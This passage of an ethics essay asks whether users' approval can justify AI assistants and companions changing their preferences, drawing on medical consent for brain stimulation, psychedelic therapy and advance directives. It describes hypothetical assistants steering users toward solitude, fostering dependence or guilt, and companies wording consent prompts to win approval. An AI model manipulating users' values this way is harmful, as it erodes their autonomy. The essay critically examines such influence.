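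These rates are low, but the number of conversations is large. If people had 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, which the researchers consider a conservative figure, about 48,000 would have severe potential to distort value judgments. Personal topics were riskier than average. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion.

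Users mostly asked for this influence. They wanted to know whether they were in the wrong or what they should do, and rarely challenged the answer. Anthropic stresses that they gave up their judgment voluntarily and that Claude went along. Although this could suggest that they approved of the process, someone who trusts only a chatbot's moral guidance will probably ask the chatbot whether to accept a change its developer proposes, and if she approves, she will be repeating its advice.

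The researchers studied how users felt about such conversations in a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users approved of potentially disempowering conversations at higher than average rates for all three kinds of distortion. Approval fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their values or adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own, but stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

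The apparent contrast between approval at the time and later regret only covers regret expressed in the same conversation, because the researchers did not follow anyone up. They also used regret to identify many of the cases where a distortion had happened, so the poor ratings for those conversations are unsurprising.

Regret is also a poor way to detect the most thorough influence. The brainwashed Beth would have expressed no regret, and most of the users who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them. So finding no completed distortion of value judgments is weak evidence that none occurred, as the researchers warn. In a small share of conversations, users handed over the kind of judgment on which approval depends, but the study can't show how many people's values have changed as a result.

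The researchers also tested a reward function that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not make disempowering replies much less common, but it did not make them much more common either, which is better than raw user ratings would suggest.

### Finding an earlier self to ask

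The obvious remedy is to ask people before they start using the product. Ruth's assistant could have recorded, when she first used it, how she felt about friends and solitude and what kinds of change she would welcome. The baseline should date from the last point before the product could influence the wishes behind her approval. That point may be years before the change itself.

An early record gets less useful as it ages. In three years Ruth might divorce, change jobs and come to want more quiet for reasons that have nothing to do with her assistant. If the company kept holding her to her first answers, it would risk lock-in. It is also too late to record what current users wanted before they started using these products. They could try to remember, but people who have changed don't recall their former wishes very reliably.

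Another company's product might also have shaped Ruth's wishes before she arrived. Her answer can still count, since the test is meant to assess what this company does. But a company shouldn't be able to avoid the test by having a business partner influence its users first, so the baseline should predate any influence from the company or anyone working with it.

Another option is to ask what Ruth would want now if she had never used the assistant. Ashton and Franklin describe a proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues for a recommender that serves the preferences a user would have had without it. Manipulating Ruth would not help such a recommender meet its objective, because the preferences it creates don't count. The imagined Ruth has also lived through the divorce, so her views are not out of date.

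But nobody can interview her. A company could give the assistant to a random half of a large group and, a year later, ask everyone whether they would like help enjoying solitude. Suppose 60 of every 100 users say yes, compared with 40 of every 100 non-users. At least 20 of those 60 users must have agreed because of the assistant, and possibly all 60 did, if it also put off the 40 who would otherwise have agreed. So the experiment would show that the assistant leads some people to approve, but not whether Ruth is one of them.

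The imagined Ruth may not be the better judge anyway. If the assistant helped the real Ruth recover from depression, the imagined Ruth, who never used it, might still be depressed.

A simpler method is to ask Ruth after a month without the assistant. By then the effects of flattery and passing moods might have worn off, and she might remember considerations the assistant never mentioned. A break would do less to reverse lasting changes. More than a third of the political persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured remained after a month, and Beth would come back from a month's holiday as devoted to her work as ever. The break could also distort Ruth's answer, because someone who badly misses a companion might agree to anything to get it back. A sudden break might also harm people who depend on a chatbot to get through the day. About 1 in 2,500 of the conversations with Claude showed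 severe dependence.

The remaining repair is a limit on total change, like Gandhi's five pills. It has to be measured from the first approval. If Ruth's assistant could weaken her attachment to her friends by 5% a month, asking her each time, then after a year she would have

> 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

or just over half of her original attachment. A limit of 5% from the start would have stopped it after the first month. No one can measure attachment this precisely, so in practice Ruth would need a limit she can count, such as seeing friends at least twice a week. Such a limit is crude, since she could keep seeing her friends and stop caring about them. Limits on influence during training would need a measure that a computer can calculate.

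Unlike Gandhi's oath, which restrains Gandhi himself, Ruth's limit only has to restrain her assistant. She can still choose to see her friends less, but the assistant has to stop encouraging it. A limit on total change therefore threatens her freedom less than holding her to her early preferences would. The case is harder if she asks the assistant to continue beyond the limit. Since she is an adult and the decision is hers, she should be able to move the limit, but only after some time away from the assistant, and perhaps after talking to a friend she named at the start.

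A limit can't correct a first approval that the assistant had already shaped, so it works best with an early record and time away from the assistant before any large change. Experiments are better for checking whether a company is manufacturing approval among its users in general.

### Children

All these repairs work only if there was once a competent person to ask. Suppose Mia gets an AI companion at four, and it helps shape what she finds funny, what she is ashamed of and how much she wants other children's company. There is no earlier Mia whose approval could settle whether these changes are acceptable. *Who's in Charge?* mentions children only in passing, to note that it is appropriate for them to defer to their parents.

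Parents change their children's preferences constantly, and most people think they should. A father who teaches his daughter to enjoy sharing doesn't need her prior endorsement, because he is responsible for her and sharing is good for her and her friends. He can also give permission for the companion, but his permission doesn't count as her endorsement. So the company must show that the changes are good for Mia, which would be easier for a love of reading than for a love of the companion.

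At seven, Mia can tell her parents that the companion makes her feel guilty when she switches it off, and they should take that seriously. But she can't yet judge what kind of person she would like to become. A strict limit on how much she changes overall wouldn't help either, since a child is supposed to change enormously between four and sixteen.

At sixteen, Mia may be competent to approve of further changes, but by then she has spent twelve years with the companion. A record of her wishes from before that time would contain those of a four-year-old, and nobody knows what she would have wanted at sixteen without the companion. A few months away from it might still help, especially if she spends them with people who grew up differently. Her approval afterwards would deserve some weight, though it could not show that she would have chosen the childhood she had.

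## Prior consent to medical treatments that can alter personality

Adults sometimes have to decide whether to consent to a treatment that may change how they judge it afterwards. Electrodes in the brain can make a cautious man reckless, and a single dose of a psychedelic drug can change what a patient cares about. Unlike most AI companies, which change people without asking, doctors must get consent first, so they have had to work out what that consent can justify.

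### What informed consent requires

A patient gives informed consent to a treatment when she has the capacity to make the decision, the doctor has told her the relevant facts, she understands them, and she agrees voluntarily.

*On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes the law in England and Wales, which presumes that people over 16 have the capacity to make their own decisions. An assessor who thinks a patient lacks capacity must show that she can't understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a decision, and that an impairment of her mind or brain is the reason. She may therefore have capacity for a simple decision but not for a complicated one. The brainwashed Beth would probably pass, because the test concerns her ability to decide and not where her preferences came from.

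Informed consent requires the doctor to disclose, and the patient to understand, only the facts that matter to the patient's decision. Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, gives the size of a needle as a fact that doesn't matter and a risk of infertility as one that does. The patient consents to a treatment only as the doctor described it. A surgeon who finds an infected appendix during another operation can't treat the patient's consent to that operation as permission to remove the appendix.

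Jacobs distinguishes two functions of informed consent. One is to prevent trespass, since an operation without permission would be an assault. The other is to help patients choose treatments that fit their values. Consent fails to do this if a woman who longs for children accepts a treatment without knowing that it will probably make her sterile. The two functions roughly match Enoch's concerns for sovereignty and nonalienation, and a patient's consent can satisfy the first without satisfying the second.

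### A patient with two states of mind

In deep brain stimulation, a device in the patient's chest sends a current through electrodes in the brain. Doctors use it mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, when other treatments no longer help enough. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man who had received stimulation for Parkinson's for three years. The stimulation had made him manic, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and lost the capacity to decide about his treatment.

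When the patient's doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgment returned, but he could no longer get out of bed. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) later recalled that the margin between the two conditions had narrowed as the disease progressed, until no setting left him both lucid and mobile. He could live in a nursing home, lucid but severely disabled, or in a psychiatric hospital, manic but able to move and look after himself. The doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, because he then had the capacity to decide. He chose to be manic and mobile, and they had him legally committed to a psychiatric ward, as he wished.

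This is an unusually strong form of prior endorsement. The man approved in advance of a state in which he would be unable to give approval, and he had already lived in both conditions, so he knew far more about what he was accepting than Hana does about her companion. Asking him during the mania would have been much less useful. *Ethical issues in deep brain stimulation* (Schermer, 2011) mentions manic patients who refused to let doctors adjust their stimulators because they didn't realise anything was wrong.

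A patient's answer without stimulation isn't always the better one, though. Meier and D'Sa imagine a woman with epilepsy whose seizures stop her from weighing information unless her stimulator is on. Her doctors should ask her while it is on, even though it is influencing her. That an earlier self was free of an influence is a reason to trust her answer only if she can decide without it.

Being bedridden must also have strongly influenced the man's answer. But his doctors hadn't made him ill to get his agreement, whereas an assistant that turned down Ruth's invitations would have caused the loneliness that made her agree.

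Schermer thinks dilemmas as stark as his are rare. A subtler problem arises when a patient has capacity with the stimulator on and with it off, but wants different things in each state. Meier and D'Sa describe a hypothetical woman with Parkinson's who learns that she has bowel cancer. With her stimulator on, her mood is low and she refuses a demanding operation that might remove the cancer. With it off, she feels more confident and wants the operation. They suggest that doctors routinely offer to ask such patients in both states, and they compare five ways of handling conflicting answers.

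| Which answer the doctor follows | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| The one she gives in her device's usual state | It reflects how she lives most of the time | Her usual state may change later |
| The latest | She has had the most time to think and learn | She may have spent very little time in that state |
| The earliest | It will often come from her usual state | She has had the least time to think, and the law would have to change |
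| The one she gives after reading her own reasons from the other state | She can see how the device affects her reasoning | She always reads them in one state or the other, and the process takes a lot of time |
| Neither, until the doctor finds a treatment she accepts in both states | Nobody has to choose between the states | There may be no such treatment, or so few that she has no real choice |

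Meier and D'Sa don't say whether a patient's preferences with the stimulator on or off should prevail, because that would require a theory of which self is authentic. They add that a stimulator can become part of who a patient is, so her authentic preferences may be the ones she has when it is on. Looking for a treatment that she accepts in both states resembles Carroll and colleagues' unambiguous desirability, and can likewise leave very few options.

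### How often stimulation changes people

Doctors have to know how large the risk of personality change is before they can disclose it. The estimates Schermer cites vary widely, from 2% to 28% of patients becoming manic or mildly manic after stimulation and from 1.5% to 25% becoming depressed. Researchers disagree even more about lasting changes in personality.

Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen, in *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble* (2018), argued that ethicists had taken for granted that deep brain stimulation (DBS) changes personality. They reviewed more than 1,535 articles and found a growing number of theoretical papers that mentioned changes to personality or identity, but very few studies of patients to support those claims. In a reply to critics, *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble* (2020), they warned that unfounded fears could lead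 patients to delay or refuse an operation that would help them. They still called unintended changes "a critical ethical concern".

*Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) suggests that the trial designs Gilbert and colleagues want may be unable to show whether stimulation directly causes personality change. *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021) still listed a lack of randomized trials among the limitations of the research.

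The existing studies are small and point in different directions. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, 49 people with Parkinson's and their care partners rated the characteristics the patients most feared losing, and the ratings rose after stimulation. But in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, 12 of 17 patients said they had become less extraverted, and 14 of their 17 close relatives said the patients had become more neurotic, meaning more prone to anxiety and low mood. The patients and relatives were looking back over a median of four years. Parkinson's gets worse over that time and can itself change personality, so the study can't show how much of the change came from the stimulation.

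Patients may also fail to notice a change. According to *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation motor and non-motor outcomes*, patients and caregivers rated the patients' personality similarly before surgery. Afterwards, caregivers reported significantly more apathy and disinhibition, while the patients' ratings of themselves hardly changed. The caregivers could be wrong, since caring for someone is exhausting and may affect their judgement. But if they are right, later endorsement is of little use, because a patient who hasn't noticed a change can neither approve of it nor regret it. Schermer reports a recommendation that long-term follow-up include information from someone close to the patient.

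Some patients may not have known about the risk when they agreed. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* summarises interviews with 11 patients and their 11 caregivers, who seemed to have limited awareness that personality change was a possible effect. Such patients consented to the operation but probably did not approve of a change in personality. Doctors can correct this while researchers still disagree, by telling patients that some families report such changes and that nobody knows how often stimulation causes them.

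### Psychedelic therapy and the two functions of consent

A change of personality would be a side effect for most patients with Parkinson's, but in psychedelic therapy it is harder to separate from the treatment. The patient takes a drug such as psilocybin, the active ingredient of certain mushrooms, as part of psychotherapy. Researchers have tried this for depression, addiction and the fear of death in people with cancer.

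Some patients report changes that go well beyond relief from their symptoms. Jacobs describes a trial with people who had smoked for decades, averaged 18 cigarettes a day and had tried to quit about seven times. Those who succeeded often said later that quitting was one of the least important effects of the study. Others have reported new priorities, different relationships or a lasting vegetarian diet. In an early pooled analysis of psilocybin studies, 18% of participants said their values had changed for the better, and 5% said for the worse.

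Jacobs uses Paul's argument about transformative experience to claim that consent to this therapy can perform only one of its functions, which is to authorize the treatment. It can do this because people can validly agree to things they hardly understand. He imagines someone who pays $20 to roll a die with an unknown number of sides for an unknown prize, which may be foolish but is still the gambler's own choice. Medical consent requires more understanding than the gambler has, but Jacobs thinks patients can usually gain enough if doctors warn them that their outlook may change and arrange for them to talk to former patients.

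However, he argues that they can't judge whether the treatment fits their values, because they don't know what the experience will be like and the values they would judge it by may not last. The smokers chose the trial because they badly wanted to quit, and some ended up caring more about other things.

Jacobs argues that this standard isn't too demanding for medicine, even though people consent to marriages and new jobs without knowing how these will change them. Unlike a husband or an employer, a doctor is a fiduciary, someone with a duty to act in another person's interests, and knows much more about the treatment than the patient does. Even if the patient can't tell whether the treatment suits her, the doctor has to care whether it does. Jacobs doesn't conclude that the therapy is unethical, but he wants doctors to stop calling the patient's agreement informed consent and to tell her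 plainly that she may come to regard the illness she came with as a minor matter.

His argument is stronger against the claim that patients can weigh their options fully than against the claim that they can weigh them at all. A devout woman who would find losing her faith catastrophic can refuse to take even a small risk of it. Another patient, tired of her own outlook, may welcome almost any change. Neither can put a value on every outcome, but each can compare what she has heard about the therapy with something she cares about now, so the second function can still be partly fulfilled.

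Caporuscio (2026), in *The trip is not the transformation*, questions whether psychedelics themselves transform people. She cites a study of people who attended retreats to take ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew. They gave glowing accounts of their inner transformation, but their friends and families didn't observe matching changes. She also describes a pattern in which people report radically new values but return to their old behaviour within weeks. On her view, a session produces an epiphany, a sudden and vivid view of another way to live, and any lasting transformation comes afterwards, through ordinary decisions the patient makes with a clear head. If so, the person who signs the consent form is continuous enough with the person who makes those decisions for the consent to be meaningful.

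This is a reasonable correction to the comparison with vampires, although some patients have reported lasting changes up to four and a half years after treatment. Those are also self-reports, and families might not see the same changes. That would be the reverse of what happened after brain surgery, where families saw changes that patients didn't. In both cases, the patient's account of how she has changed needs to be checked against someone else's.

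Caporuscio's reassurance doesn't apply to AI systems that people use every day. After a psychedelic session, a patient goes home and decides for herself what to do about it. But if Ruth has an epiphany about solitude, her assistant suggests a novel the next morning and drafts a polite excuse for her to send to her friends. The assistant has the most influence on the ordinary decisions that turn an epiphany into a new way of life.

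### Consent that binds a later self

A patient who agrees to psychedelic therapy can still change her mind before the session. Some psychiatric patients want to give up that freedom in advance. People with bipolar disorder have episodes of mania and depression, usually with healthier periods in between. During a manic episode, someone may feel wonderful, spend her savings and refuse treatment. While she is well, she can write a self-binding directive that lists the signs of an episode, such as three nights without sleep, and asks doctors to treat her when those signs appear, even if she objects. Dutch law provides for these directives, which are also called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could safely hear the Sirens.

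In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), Tania Gergel and colleagues reported an online survey of people in the UK with this diagnosis. Of the 565 who explained their views on such directives, 463 (82%) were in favour, 65 (12%) were against, and the rest were ambivalent. Among the supporters, 89% said their main reason was that illness brings a definite shift to distorted thinking. Some opponents worried about practical arrangements or human rights, while others defended the validity of their thinking when unwell.

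The respondents had volunteered, and they were judging an idea, so the survey can't show how people feel after a doctor has treated them against their will. But they knew both frames of mind from experience. They also expected to recover, and a person who recovers returns to the frame of mind in which she signed her directive and can then reread it and revoke it.

Ruth's earlier self may never come back, so the case for these directives doesn't support holding her to what she wanted in January. It better supports short-term limits, such as a gambler's request that his AI assistant refuse to place bets after midnight. By morning he can judge whether the limit was a good idea. Alice's request that her assistant refuse to order fast food falls in between, because her evening hunger passes but doesn't impair her judgment as mania would.

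The philosopher Ronald Dworkin and the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed about the case of Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who would never regain her earlier self. A medical student who described her said she read mystery novels without keeping her place and painted the same shapes day after day, and he thought her one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin supposes that before her illness she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease if she developed Alzheimer's. If she then caught life-threatening pneumonia, the document would refuse antibiotics that would cure it.

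Dworkin thinks respect for Margo's autonomy requires doctors to follow the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern whether a person's life goes well by their own convictions. Margo can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, but on his account she still has an interest in her life ending as she thought it should. Doctors might have other good reasons to treat her, such as compassion, but acting on them would override her autonomy.

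In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser objects that healthy people know little about what life with dementia is like, and that nobody has to inform them before they sign an advance directive, as a doctor must before an operation. Some also care less about the shape of their lives than Dworkin supposes. Competent patients often change their minds when an illness proves more bearable than they feared, and a strict rule of following directives would deny Margo the benefit of such a change. Dresser also doubts, as Parfit might, whether the woman who signed is closely enough connected to Margo to decide for her.

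Dresser has the better case about the antibiotics, since following the document would end a happy life based on a guess. But Dworkin is right that Margo's happiness doesn't show that her earlier wishes no longer apply. If it did, anyone could cancel another person's commitments by making her forget them and keeping her content, which is roughly what Alice's assistant did.

Dworkin's argument for following the document depends on Margo's loss of capacity. Ruth in December can still think about her life as a whole, so his argument gives no reason to overrule her. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska would require even less of a person before respecting their current wishes, because she argues that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things after they have lost the ability to plan. In medicine, a competent patient's latest decision also takes priority over her earlier ones, so a doctor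 who began a treatment with her consent can't continue it once she tells him to stop.

### What carries over to AI

This priority for later refusals is the easiest part of medical practice to apply to AI. Jacobs mentions that some practitioners who give psychedelics illegally follow a stricter version. Because patients are unusually suggestible under the drug, these practitioners ask for permission to touch them both before the session and during it. A patient can withdraw her permission while under the drug, but she can't give it for the first time then. An AI companion could likewise stop as soon as Hana objects, but wait until she is calmer before accepting her agreement to anything new.

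Other parts of medical consent depend on conditions that AI companies seldom meet. A surgeon implants a stimulator on a known day, so it is clear when the patient must approve. With daily use of a companion, the change happens on no particular day. Long-term psychotherapy is a closer comparison, because neither the therapist nor the client knows at the start where it will lead. Some writers on therapy think the therapist can deal with this by explaining developments as they arise and leaving the client free to stop. Others, whom Jacobs quotes, reply that a client who has become deeply attached to the therapist may no longer be free to decline. The same worry applies to Hana, so asking for her consent repeatedly is necessary but may not be enough.

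Patients can also rely on their doctor's duties to them. If Jacobs is right that a patient can't fully judge whether a treatment suits her, it matters a great deal that someone competent has judged it likely to help and must answer for that judgment. The company behind Hana's companion profits when she keeps talking to it and generally has no comparable duty to put her interests first. Medicine has conflicts of interest too, and Schermer warns about device manufacturers' influence on research, but a patient's doctor usually doesn't own the company that makes the device. Doctors also reserve brain stimulation for people with severe illnesses that other treatments haven't helped. Few people need a chatbot that badly, so a smaller risk to their personality should be enough to count against using one.

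AI companies could match or surpass medicine in collecting evidence. The studies of personality after brain stimulation had 17 and 49 patients, while Kirk and colleagues' chatbot experiment had more than 2,000 participants. That experiment lasted only four weeks, but a company with millions of users could follow volunteers for years and ask their families what they had noticed. The company would also need outside review. Companies can usually change an AI companion's personality overnight without asking anyone, whereas an ethics committee has to approve a trial of brain stimulation before it begins. Some experts have also proposed a public registry of trials and single cases, so that researchers can't publish only their successes.

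A stimulator's off switch is harder to reproduce with AI. When doctors turn off a stimulator, most of its psychological effects fade within hours, although the electrodes leave scars and years of stimulation may cause irreversible changes. Hana can close her account in a minute, but her habits and attachments will remain.

A company could still use Meier and D'Sa's idea of asking the same person in two states. It could ask Hana whether she wants to spend more time with her companion, once in the companion's usual affectionate voice and again a day later in a plain message from the company. If she says yes only to the affectionate voice, the company shouldn't treat that as approval. If she says yes both times, the company has ruled out the voice's momentary effect, but not the effect of listening to it for three years.

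## Asking people in advance

Before a company can ask Hana to approve of how its companion may change her, it has to know what that change is likely to be. Ashton and Franklin propose "preference-change consent", in which a recommender system asks users before showing them an item that would change their preferences. This also requires knowing the likely change in advance. They model their proposal on film classification, which describes a film's content rather than its effect on viewers.

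The proposal needs a forecast of the preference shift, a description of it that the user understands, a question that doesn't sway the user, and a company that records the answer and follows it.

### Forecasting the change

Film classifiers watch the same film that every viewer will see, but a recommender system assembles a different sequence for each user. People like Ruth drift because of a year of suggestions rather than any one item, so the company has to forecast the effect of its whole policy. It can do this by experiment, as Kirk and colleagues did over four weeks, but the result will be an average, not a forecast for Ruth.

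Leaving the forecasting to users might not work, even though they know themselves better than the company does. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked 7,130 adults to name their favourite music, food, hobby and kind of holiday, and their best friend. Some participants, chosen at random, said whether each of these had been different ten years earlier, and the others predicted whether each would be different ten years later. At each age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. The gap was smaller among people over fifty but did not disappear.

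In a smaller experiment, participants would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others would pay only $80 to see a concert that week by the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

This method depends on people remembering their past selves correctly. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, wrote that the effect would be easier to believe with data on actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues did have such data for personality, from 3,808 Americans who filled in a questionnaire twice, about ten years apart. Their two sets of answers scored 0.52 on a measure where 1 means no change. In the researchers' own sample, remembered change scored 0.51 and predicted change 0.65, so people seem to have remembered past change accurately but predicted too little future change. The comparison is rough because the samples and questionnaires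 were different.

The science writer Berreby reports a subtler objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Suppose each of someone's five favourites has a 40% chance of changing. Her best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, so she predicts no changes, although she should expect two. She has made no mistake, but in this study she would seem to have the illusion. Participants had originally answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", on which she could express her doubt. On that scale the standardised effect was about a third as large, which suggests that Ellenberg was partly right. His objection doesn't apply to another experiment, in which 1,163 adults rated how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they would. They too expected less change than older people reported.

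Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, avoided the problem of memory by using data on 2,390 Americans surveyed three times, about nine years apart. They concluded that most people either predicted their satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson drew the opposite conclusion from the same data in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*. Busseri and Harris (2020) traced the disagreement to whether one considers the direction of a change or only its size. On size alone, 38% of participants were accurate, 26% expected too much change and 36% too little. Expecting too little change was therefore only somewhat more common than expecting too much, and these findings concern life satisfaction, which isn't a preference.

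The illusion is probably real but smaller than the original article suggests. The Psychologist also reports differences between Japanese and American adults, so a company couldn't correct for the illusion the same way everywhere. More importantly for consent, Urminsky found that participants underestimated how much they would change in personality, values and performance, and especially neglected changes for the worse. Hana may therefore find it easier to imagine becoming a better talker than becoming lonelier.

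Economists describe a related error, projection bias, in which people assume that their future tastes will be closer to their present ones than they turn out to be. In a model by George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, the prediction is a weighted average:

> predicted enjoyment = (1 − α) × enjoyment under the future taste + α × enjoyment under the present taste

where α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the bias. In the scores used earlier for Ruth, a sociable person gives an evening with friends 6 and an evening alone 2, while a solitary person gives them 2 and 12. If α is one half, the sociable Ruth predicts that after the change she would give friends 4 and solitude 7. She expects a mild preference for staying in, which would leave room for her friends, and she would actually get a very strong one.

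So the company has to supply the forecast, and it should tell Ruth what happened to earlier users instead of asking whether she expects to change. Even then, she may think she is an exception.

### Describing it

Suppose the company tells Ruth that its assistant tends to make people "more self-sufficient". She may picture someone who enjoys spending a weeknight with a book, while the people in the company's data have stopped answering the phone.

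In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) asked 21 participants to judge whether a computer-controlled character, picking apples in a small grid of orchards, was behaving "respectfully". Participants used 12 different criteria in total, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard. One person used a single criterion, three people used seven each, and only one pair of participants used the same set. If people disagree this much about what "respectfully" means, a company can't assume that a user who accepts "more self-sufficient" has accepted what its engineers mean by it.

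Examples may work better than adjectives. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender system could show a user what it has inferred about their tastes, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and which films led to that inference. If the user said the inference was wrong, the system would treat those viewings as an anomaly. A company could describe a future change just as concretely by telling Ruth how many evenings a week similar users spent with friends before and after a year with the assistant.

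### How a question can shape its answer

Asking people might create the opinion it was meant to discover. Psychologists who study the construction of preferences support this worry. They hold that, in unfamiliar situations, people form preferences while answering instead of recalling ones they already have.

Blair and colleagues saw this happen, although they were trying to help people express their values more accurately. Their system showed each participant a few examples and asked for comments. A language model then guessed the participant's criteria, suggested others, and asked whether those mattered. Some participants kept their original definition of respect, but several revised theirs after reading the suggestions. Seven of the 21 went through the examples again, a step meant for people whose views had changed.

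The researchers regard these revisions as a benefit of reflection, and they may well be right. A participant who had forgotten about litter, and decided on reflection that dropping it was disrespectful, now has a better definition. But a model that suggests criteria can also steer people through which ones it suggests. An assistant that asked Ruth whether she had considered how tiring parties are, but never mentioned how dull a February alone can be, would lead her towards saying yes.

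### Recording an answer that may change

People may answer even a well-worded question differently a week later. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as how many children depended on them and how many years of life they stood to gain. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six of these came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats.

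On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were least consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other. Carelessness probably doesn't fully explain this, since people who took longer to decide were slightly less consistent.

The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. The longer the gap between two sessions, the more the two models differed, though the trend was weak. Some participants came to rely on fewer features. That would be a reason to follow their later answers if they had worked out what mattered to them, but not if they were tired, and Keswani and colleagues stress that it's impossible to tell which from choices alone.

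These results cover two weeks at most, and many people dropped out. Of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. The questions were also about strangers' kidneys, not the participants' own futures. Ruth has thought about her friends for longer than most people have thought about transplants, so her answers may be steadier. But her decision has large advantages on both sides, and people wavered most on decisions of that kind.

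This matters a great deal if the company may keep asking. Suppose Ruth would refuse the offer four times out of five, and each answer is independent of the others. If the company asks once, it has a 20% chance of a yes. If it asks every month until she agrees, its chance of getting a yes within five months is

> 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

A fairer rule would require a yes on two separate days and treat any refusal as final until Ruth raises the subject herself. That cuts the chance of a mistaken approval to 4%. But if Ruth would accept four times out of five, she would now pass only 64% of the time. This seems a reasonable tradeoff for a change that is hard to reverse.

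The company also has to obey her answer. If it removes the words "enjoy solitude" from the assistant's goals but still trains it to keep her at home with long novels, she will still come to enjoy solitude. Her refusal has to cover the shift however the assistant causes it, so the company must keep checking for it.

### What people say about AI influence

A company might hope to avoid all this by finding out what people in general think. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 short written answers to a question about how an AI language model should behave. 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, more than opposed any other trait. Only 12 people, about 1%, wanted it.

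The 18% figure covers more than attempts to change what people want. A researcher read each answer and marked which of about fifty values it mentioned. The category for influence included any wish that the AI be neutral or unbiased, so it combined people who wanted to make their own decisions with people who objected to a political slant. A second researcher independently marked a tenth of the answers. Across all the categories, the two agreed moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

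The question also didn't mention influence. About four in five respondents never brought it up, perhaps because they had no view or took neutrality for granted. The respondents came from 75 countries, but they were English speakers who do online tasks for pay, and few were from Africa, Asia or South America.

The result is a good reason for developers not to assume that users welcome influence, but it doesn't show whether a particular user approves of a particular change. Someone who wrote that AI should be neutral may have been thinking of elections, and might willingly pay for a trainer that pushes her to exercise. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found similar differences in what people meant by truthfulness, the most popular request. Some meant claims with sources, while others meant opinions that experts might reject. Silence is even less informative, and a company that treated the other 82%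 as having agreed would be relying on their failure to object.

### Asking less often and more carefully

A user who sees a hundred recommendations a day and takes five seconds to answer a question about each would lose more than eight minutes a day. Most people would soon click yes without reading, as many already do with website cookie notices. This consent fatigue favours whoever benefits from a yes, so asking about every item would protect Ruth less than asking a few times a year about changes that matter.

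Reflective dialogue suits those few occasions. Blair and colleagues' conversations averaged 16 minutes in the study about respect and 18 minutes in a second study, in which nine people judged dilemmas facing a self-driving car. Ten such conversations a year would take Ruth about three hours. The researchers used the record of each conversation to predict how the participant would judge new cases. Adjusted for how common each verdict was, their predictions about respect were right 68% of the time, compared with 59% without the reflective part. For the car, the figures were 65% and 53%.

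However, participants judged the new cases after the conversation. If the conversation had changed someone's definition of respect, a model with access to the transcript would predict that person's judgments more accurately. The gains therefore show only that the record matched what people thought afterwards. To test whether it also matched what they had thought before, researchers could ask a random half of the participants to judge the cases before the conversation. Another limitation is that all 30 participants came from one university.

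Standing permissions would further reduce the number of questions. Ruth could decide in advance that her assistant may always give her new facts and remind her of goals she has set, must ask before it repeatedly suggests something she hasn't requested, and may never appeal to guilt. She could also let it influence her taste in music but not her friendships. Some survey respondents already answered in this way, ruling out a behaviour unless the user asked for it. Letting users set their own permissions would also accommodate their disagreements. Any single default would displease many people, since 131 respondents wanted AI to seem human and 76 wanted the opposite.

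The weakness of standing permissions is that someone has to classify each message by type. By the thirtieth evening, "your book is waiting" is hardly a reminder, but an assistant that gains from sending it will tend to classify it as one. Ruth's permissions could therefore limit how often the assistant may do something as well as what it may do. They should also expire so that the company has to review them with her, perhaps after a year, since weekly reviews would bring back the fatigue.

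### Who writes the question

The company that gains from Ruth's approval usually also words the request for it. It could ask, "Would you like to feel more at peace in your own company?" or "Would you like more suggestions for evenings at home? Most people who accept see their friends less after a year." Both questions may be honest, but they will probably get different numbers of approvals. If the company tries several wordings on different users and keeps whichever gets the most approvals, it will end up with a persuasive question even if nobody intended to write one.

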